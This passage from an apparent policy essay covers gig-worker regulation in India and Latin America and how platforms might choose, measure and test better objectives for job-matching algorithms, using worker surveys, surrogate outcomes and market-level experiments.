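A company might also avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points to a related gap in Europe, where a key article of data protection law focuses on decisions based solely on automated processing.

The Indian states of Rajasthan, Jharkhand and Bihar have also passed comparable laws, according to Vision IAS's *Telangana Legislative Assembly passed the Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers* (2026), and Telangana's legislature did so in March 2026. Gupta, in *Beyond the app*, says Telangana's law has strong safeguards on algorithmic transparency. The law's start date is unclear. The Government of Telangana (2026) issued an order in June on when the *Telangana Platform Based Gig Workers (Registration, Social Security and Welfare) Act* would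 begin, but in August Deccan Chronicle's *State Govt Finalises Guidelines For Gig Workers Welfare Act* (2026) still gave 15 August as the likely date.

India's national Code on Social Security, in force since November 2025, covers insurance and pensions but doesn't regulate how algorithms assign work. To qualify for benefits, a worker must work 90 days in a financial year with one platform, or a total of 120 days across several, according to Business Standard's *Gig workers' social security* (2026). A rider with 80 days on one app and 35 on another would not qualify. Nitesh Kumar Das of the Gig Workers Association wants basic health and accident cover to start at registration, since a new rider can have an accident in the first week.

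Platforms will pay 1–2% of turnover toward these benefits, capped at 5% of what they pay workers, but by 10 November the government had not announced the rate or the start date. Karnataka's law sets a welfare fee of 1–5% of each payment to a worker. Neither charge rises when a platform divides the same orders among more riders, so neither discourages an oversupply of riders.

Several Latin American countries regulate algorithms more directly. Mexico's reform, which took effect in June 2025, requires platforms to give workers a written policy on how algorithms manage their work. Uruguay passed a law in 2025 that gives platform workers a right to an explanation of automated decisions. An explanation should help a driver whose account the software closed by mistake, but it can do little for a rider in the crowded delivery zone, whose pay is low because the platform has signed up 26 more people.

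Chile's law, in force since 2022, comes closer to addressing that problem. It sets a minimum hourly payment 20% above the minimum wage, partly to make up for time spent waiting. The supplement covers that waiting time only if workers spend at least 83% of their logged-in time on work that counts toward the minimum. In the invented zone, even if the ride to the restaurant counts, the share would be 79% with 48 riders and 46% with 74.

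## Choosing and testing a better objective

Chile's minimum payment protects hourly pay, which delivery apps can calculate from their own records. Most other parts of worker welfare don't appear in those records, so a platform that wants to target them has to start by asking people.

### Calling workers after a job

The simplest method, suggested earlier for improving recommenders, is to phone a random sample of workers after a job. The caller could ask what they were paid, how many hours they spent, including travel and waiting, whether anything unsafe happened, and whether they would take the job again. The platform could also call the employer to ask whether the worker turned up, what the job cost and whether they would hire the same person again. If employers report paying 800 rupees and workers report receiving 600, the platform should investigate.

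The platform can limit the cost by calling only a sample of workers. About 400 completed calls are enough to estimate the share of workers who would take the job again to within five percentage points, whether the platform arranges 10,000 jobs a month or a million. At an illustrative 60 rupees per completed call, that comes to 24,000 rupees a month. Choosing between two similar algorithms costs much more, because measuring the difference in that share to within two points could take 4,800 calls for each algorithm, or 576,000 rupees in total.

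Some workers won't answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose 700 of 1,000 workers would take their job again. If 80% of them answer the phone but only 40% of the dissatisfied workers do, the platform will hear from 560 satisfied workers and 120 dissatisfied ones, and will report 82% satisfaction instead of 70%. Without knowing anything about the 320 who didn't answer, it could say only that the true share lies between 56% and 88%. Calling in the evening and offering phone credit would help narrow that range.

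Phone surveys can achieve high response rates. In Jordan, the International Rescue Committee, an aid organization, ran a job-search program as an experiment with 3,770 Syrian refugees and local jobseekers. Quinn, Caria and colleagues (2020) report in *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* that phone surveys missed only 1.2% of participants after six weeks and about 4.5% after four months. Staff had enrolled the participants in person, so a platform that has only its workers' phone numbers will probably get lower response rates.

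Workers who answer may still hide problems if they think they could lose work by complaining. An outside organization could make the calls and give the platform only totals, but the Jordanian experiment suggests that people don't automatically trust an outsider. A stranger made the six-week calls, and the staff members who had enrolled the participants made the later ones. Among Syrians who got no special help, 2.7% told the stranger they had paid work. About two weeks later, 9.1% told the staff they knew. Some may have found jobs in between, but the researchers think many refugees had been unwilling to tell a stranger about informal work. With familiar callers, though, people may exaggerate how well they are doing to please someone who has helped them.

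For the most sensitive questions, survey researchers sometimes use a coin toss. The caller asks whether the employer withheld any pay. The worker tosses a coin privately, says yes if it lands on heads and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from workers who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who tossed tails, so the true share is about 20%. Nobody can tell from a single yes whether that worker's pay was withheld. However, the method needs more calls than asking directly to reach the same precision, and workers have to understand and trust it.

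### Asking what people want before placing them

Platforms can also ask workers which jobs they prefer before matching them. *How important are matching frictions in the labor market?* (Banerjee and Chiplunkar, 2020) studied 538 trainees at Skills Academy, an Indian vocational training firm whose managers arrange job interviews for trainees. The trainees ranked realistic jobs that differed in pay, location and benefits. When the managers guessed each trainee's favorite, their picks averaged 7.2 on the trainee's own scale, where 11 was the best.

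For the shorter courses, 15–20% of the firm's payment depended on trainees being employed for three months. This gave the firm a motive to find out what trainees wanted, but its managers hadn't asked them.

The researchers then told managers the four favorite jobs of about half the trainees in each class, chosen by lottery. These trainees were 10.7 percentage points more likely to get an interview for one of their favorites, an increase of almost half. *Filling the gap* (Caria and Lessing 2019) reports that an early version of the study found more job offers and higher retention. The later versions support a narrower claim. About 36% of the comparison group got an offer. Almost the same share of trainees whose favorites were shared got one, but for jobs they liked better. They were also more likely to be working in a job they liked after three months. After six months, only 1–2% of either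 group were still in the job where the firm had placed them. The abstract of the published paper, Banerjee and Chiplunkar (2024), also reports better retention at three months but not at six.

A platform that counted offers would have recorded no benefit, even though trainees preferred the result. Asking trainees for their rankings was also easy. Those told that their rankings would probably affect their interviews gave essentially the same rankings as those told that they probably wouldn't.

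Asking jobseekers about their expectations can also be useful. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, identified a large group of unemployed people who were too pessimistic to search hard or aim high. The researchers encouraged this group to search more and apply for better-paid jobs in the occupations they already had in mind, whereas most digital services advise jobseekers to consider other occupations. Their search effort, reservation wages and reemployment all improved. Raising hopes had seemed to harm the graduates on Job Shikari, who were too optimistic to begin with, so a platform needs to know what people expect before it tries to change their expectations.

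### Early measures that predict later ones

A platform can use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that predicts a later one, to evaluate each change to its software without waiting a year to learn whether it led to lasting jobs. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies do this, describes a surrogate index as a prediction of the long-run result based on one or more short-run measures and people's characteristics.

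Suppose past records show that 60% of workers who stay in a job for a month are employed a year later, compared with 5% of those who leave sooner. If a new ranking raises the share who stay a month from 50% to 60%, the index predicts that employment after a year will rise from 32.5% to 38%.

This prediction assumes, first, that the ranking affects employment after a year only by getting more people through the first month. That would be false if the new ranking favored jobs that pay a bonus on day 30 but are too unpleasant to keep for much longer. The second assumption is that nothing unrecorded, such as motivation, makes people both stay a month and find lasting work. If motivation explains much of the pattern, persuading less motivated people to stay a month will help them less than the index predicts. In the worst case, a change improves the short-term measure and makes the long-term outcome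 worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the surrogate paradox.

Short-term measures can also underestimate a program's long-term benefit. Job Corps, an American program for disadvantaged young people, lowered participants' earnings at first because they were training instead of working. By the fourth year they were earning more than the control group. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that a standard surrogate index substantially underestimated this gain. A platform that judged courses by early earnings might drop the most useful ones.

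*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) tests several methods on a Californian program that helped welfare recipients look for work in the 1980s and followed them for nine years. Assuming that the average effect in the first eight years would continue into the ninth gave the wrong answer. A surrogate index was more accurate when it included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment, and when it covered more years, but few platforms have such long records.

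### An algorithm that pursued the wrong month

The experiment in Jordan is a rare case where researchers could see how much the choice of an early measure mattered. In the journal version, Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of treatment. The control group got a leaflet and 4 dinars (about $6). Others also got a cash grant of 65 dinars (about $92), information about interviews and workers' rights, or a "nudge" (a planning calendar and text reminders).

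An algorithm assigned the four treatments. It divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience, and used earlier participants' results to estimate the chance that each treatment was the best one for each group. For a fifth of new participants, it picked a treatment at random with equal odds. For the rest, it chose each treatment with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being best. If cash had an estimated 60% chance of being best for a group, a new member of that group had a 53% chance of getting it. Every treatment kept at least a 5% chance, so the researchers could keep learning about all of them.

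The algorithm assigned people to treatments to maximize paid employment after six weeks. No treatment changed employment by as much as one percentage point on average, so by the end the algorithm was still assigning roughly a quarter of people to each. Assignments shifted most for less educated Syrian women with no work experience, almost 60% of whom were getting cash by the last week. Later surveys of the Syrians showed very different results.

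| Effect on Syrians' employment, in percentage points | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | +1.3 | +5.2 | +3.8 |
| Information | −0.4 | +4.7 | +1.9 |
| Nudge | +0.5 | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| Control group's employment rate | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.2% |

None of the six-week effects is statistically significant, but the effects of cash at two and four months are. Cash also raised earnings by about two-thirds after four months. Caria and colleagues then simulated the same algorithm with two-month employment as its target. Splitting people equally between the treatments would have raised employment from 11.2% to 12.4%, while the algorithm would have raised it to 13.4%, nearly doubling the gain.

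The goals of the aid organization and its donors, who wanted people in formal jobs, largely determined the original target. In group discussions, however, men said that day work in plumbing, carpentry or painting paid better than factory jobs, and many women wanted to run a business from home. Much of the employment recorded in the two-month survey paid just under the formal minimum wage, which suggests it was informal. The six-week measure was therefore too early and also seems to have missed the kind of work many people preferred.

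Even two-month employment would have been a poor guide to well-being among the Jordanians. Those who got cash reported higher well-being but were, if anything, slightly less likely to have a job after four months. Caria and colleagues suggest that the money may have allowed them to turn down bad jobs.

The researchers also checked whether six-week employment was a valid surrogate for employment after four months. They couldn't reject that it was, but they saw signs that cash helped Syrians in ways the early measure didn't capture. They conclude that short-term employment was not systematically misleading, but also not very informative. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) reanalyzes the experiment without assuming that each group has a single best treatment. Its estimates are generally more conservative, but it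 still finds that choosing treatments to suit each group helped the Syrians.

### Combining the gains

Good measurements don't settle whose gains should count. One option is a weighted sum. It multiplies the earlier formulas for the worker's and the employer's gains by A and B, and multiplies the platform's gain, which is the fee f less running costs r, by C:

A(w + a − s − o) + B(v − w − f − k) + C(f − r)

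Raising the wage, w, by one rupee changes this total by A − B, and raising the fee by one rupee changes it by C − B. With equal weights, neither increase changes the total. If workers' gains count double, paying the Delhi laborer 400 rupees instead of 200 adds 200 to the total. The welfare score in the French experiments is the special case in which only workers count.

A platform could instead choose the ranking that earns the most revenue while giving every group of workers at least a minimum gain. Or it could choose the ranking whose worst-off group gains the most. The next table compares four invented rankings on a platform where half the workers are established and half are newcomers. The figures are average monthly gains in rupees per worker.

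| | Established workers | Newcomers | All workers | Employers | Platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 500 | 50 | 275 | 300 | **200** | 775 |
| Ranking 2 | 700 | 100 | 400 | 350 | 120 | **870** |
| Ranking 3 | 400 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 150 | 750 |
| Ranking 4 | 300 | **250** | 275 | 250 | 100 | 625 |

A platform that maximizes only revenue would choose ranking 1. It would choose ranking 2 if it maximized an equally weighted sum, and also if it counted workers' gains double. It would choose ranking 3 if it maximized revenue with a minimum of 150 rupees for each group, and ranking 4 if it protected the worst-off group.

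Each rule has a weakness. The weighted sum leaves newcomers with 100 rupees because the large gains of established workers make up for it. A minimum gives the platform no reason to do more for newcomers once they reach 150 rupees, and the result depends on where the minimum is set. Raising it to 210 would force the platform to choose ranking 4. A minimum does at least show what it costs to protect newcomers. Moving from ranking 3 to ranking 4 gives each newcomer 50 rupees and takes 100 from each established worker. Employers also lose 50 rupees per worker and the platform loses 50 per worker in revenue, which many people would think too much.

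Protecting the worst-off also requires precise measurement. Suppose ten groups of workers are all equally satisfied, at 70%, and the platform surveys 40 people in each by phone. By chance alone, the lowest-scoring group will on average score about 11 points below its true level. The platform could redesign its ranking every month to help a different group that is no worse off than the others.

Computer scientists have mostly worked on a simpler goal, maximizing the expected number of matches. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (2021), by Su, Bayoumi and Joachims, describes an algorithm that ranks options for all users together, taking into account that both sides have to want a match and that each can accept only so many. The expected number of matches is hard to maximize directly, so the algorithm maximizes a lower bound, a value the expected number can't fall below.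 In tests on artificial and real data, it consistently produced more matches than the methods the researchers compared it with.

Like optimal transport, this approach deals with crowding. But the researchers use "social welfare" to mean the total number of matches, so an afternoon's work counts as much as a year's. They leave fairness to future research and leave open how errors in the estimated chances of a match affect the results. A platform could weight each match by its gains, as estimated from follow-up calls, but it would then also need to find out how errors in those estimates affect the rankings.

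### How people would game the new measure

Follow-up calls are informative partly because nobody has much reason to influence the answers. Once a recruiter's income depends on whether workers say they would take a job again, recruiters and employers could improve the answers without improving the job. A recruiter could coach workers on what to say or avoid those who tend to complain, and an employer could hint that a bad report will mean no more shifts.

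Surrogates have the same problem. In the earlier example, 60% of workers who stayed a month had a job a year later. Suppose 70% stay a month at first. A recruiter paid for each of them then gives workers a small bonus on day 31, which raises the share to 85%. The index now predicts that 51% of workers will have jobs after a year, up from 42%, plus a few early leavers in each case. If the additional workers all quit once they have the bonus and do no better than other early leavers, the share who actually have jobs after a year stays the same.

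A platform could check whether its early measure still predicts the later one by continuing to call a small random sample of workers after six months and a year. It helps if the recruiter doesn't know in advance which workers will get a call. The platform could also leave some questions out of its targets and check whether the answers to them improve along with the rest. If reported satisfaction rises while reported hourly pay falls, someone should listen to the recordings.

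### Testing whole markets

As the Danish trial showed, testing a new algorithm on only some users can mislead a company when users compete for the same work. Suppose a town has 100 painters and 50 jobs, and a new ranking moves a random half of the painters up the list. If 35 of them get jobs, compared with 15 of the others, the test will appear to show that the ranking raises employment by 40 percentage points. But the town still has 50 jobs, so the true effect on employment is zero. The test can also understate the ranking's benefit, because if the ranking attracts more clients, the comparison group may get more work too.

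The Indian placement experiment had this difficulty because trainees in the same class shared interviews. Banerjee and Chiplunkar illustrate it with three people, here given invented jobs. Asha prefers the hotel, then the clinic, then the shop. Binita prefers the hotel, then the shop, then the clinic. Chitra prefers the clinic, then the shop, then the hotel. The manager has placed Asha in the clinic, Binita in the hotel and Chitra in the shop. The manager then learns that Asha's first choice is the hotel, so she moves Asha there and Binita to the clinic. Asha goes from her second choice to her first, while Binita goes from her first to her last. Comparing the two women would make the new information look very beneficial.

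To estimate what happened to the others, the researchers modeled how managers assigned interviews. They concluded that the information made the trainees it described 9.5 percentage points more likely to get an interview for a favorite job, and that the rest of the class did no worse on average. This assumes that managers never leave two trainees who would both gain by swapping interviews. Randomizing entire classes would have avoided the assumption but required nearly twice as many classes, which the researchers couldn't afford.

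A platform could test the new ranking by randomizing across towns. It might choose 40 towns far enough apart that few people commute between them, introduce the ranking in a random 20, and compare all workers' earnings in the two groups. It should also survey people who find work on street corners, since they may lose jobs to those on the app. The platform could also vary the share of users who get the new ranking from town to town, as researchers did with counseling in France and job-search advice in Denmark.

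The drawback is that workers in the same town tend to have similar results, because a new factory or a flood affects all of them. With m workers in each town and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the sample is worth as much as an ordinary one of this size:

total workers / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 40 towns have 500 workers each and the correlation is only 0.02, surveying all 20,000 is about as informative as surveying 1,800 unrelated people. Adding towns helps much more than adding workers in the same towns. A ride-hailing company can test more cheaply by switching a whole city between two algorithms on random days, although that can't reveal slow changes such as drivers quitting.

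### Who should choose the objective

A private platform has the data and can change its software quickly, but it has to earn money. The firm that trained Banerjee and Chiplunkar's participants stood to gain from better matches and still overlooked them, so some improvements may cost a company very little. Others, such as capping applications on a site that charges for them, would reduce revenue, so a platform is unlikely to make them voluntarily.

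A public employment service can pursue goals that bring in no money, as the French service did when it tested recommendations designed to maximize total employment. But public control doesn't ensure a good target. U-rec, whose weights came from the same service, did poorly for jobseekers. India's DDU-GKY training scheme guarantees every trainee a placement, but only about 60% of its 1.3 million trainees had received one, according to Chakravorty (2024).

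*Text4Jobs Ghana*, a free pilot service, shows what a public service for informal workers might look like. People could reach it by dialing a short code on any phone, and a call center helped those who couldn't fill in a form. Lambon-Quayefio, Asante and colleagues (2023) built it partly to inform a system that the labor ministry was developing, as they describe in *Making digitisation more inclusive for job matching*. The software matched jobs to people by education, type of work and location, which matters because a long commute can use up much of a low wage.

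In ten weeks, 1,312 jobseekers and 249 employers registered. The researchers surveyed 820 of the jobseekers and 181 of the employers. They credit the service with helping about 152 people find work, which is roughly the number of surveyed jobseekers who said they had a job. But only about a quarter of jobseekers reported getting several messages about suitable vacancies, and about half of those who were matched applied. Some of the 152 therefore probably found work in other ways, and the study had no comparison group.

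Researchers outside commercial platforms have also produced stronger evidence. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* that AI matching increased refugees' employment. Marsheck lists other trials in progress, including one of a career-guidance tool in Kenya and one of a French system that uses administrative data to recommend applicants for vacancies.

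Workers can own the platform. Up & Go, a booking site that cleaning cooperatives in New York launched in 2017, kept about 5% of what clients paid, a rate at the bottom of the ITUC's range for platforms. Members of a cooperative have good reason to care about their own pay and safety, but less reason to care about people who want to join. In the invented delivery zone, where each new rider lowers the others' pay, the first 48 riders would probably vote to close the list, and the 26 who wanted to join would have no vote. A small cooperative may also struggle to pay for software and attract enough clients. There seems to be no randomized evidence on whether workers gain by joining one.

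A regulator is poorly placed to write a ranking algorithm, but it can set minimum standards for every company, so that platforms don't lose business to competitors by treating workers well. The driver lockouts in New York show that companies may meet such a standard in ways that hurt some workers. A regulator could watch for this by requiring platforms to pay for independent follow-up calls and publish the results, including those for workers who have lost access. This need not cost much. The 400 calls in the earlier example would cost 24,000 rupees a month, about a quarter of what Karnataka's welfare fee would raise at its lowest rate from a platform that pays its workers 10 million rupees a month.
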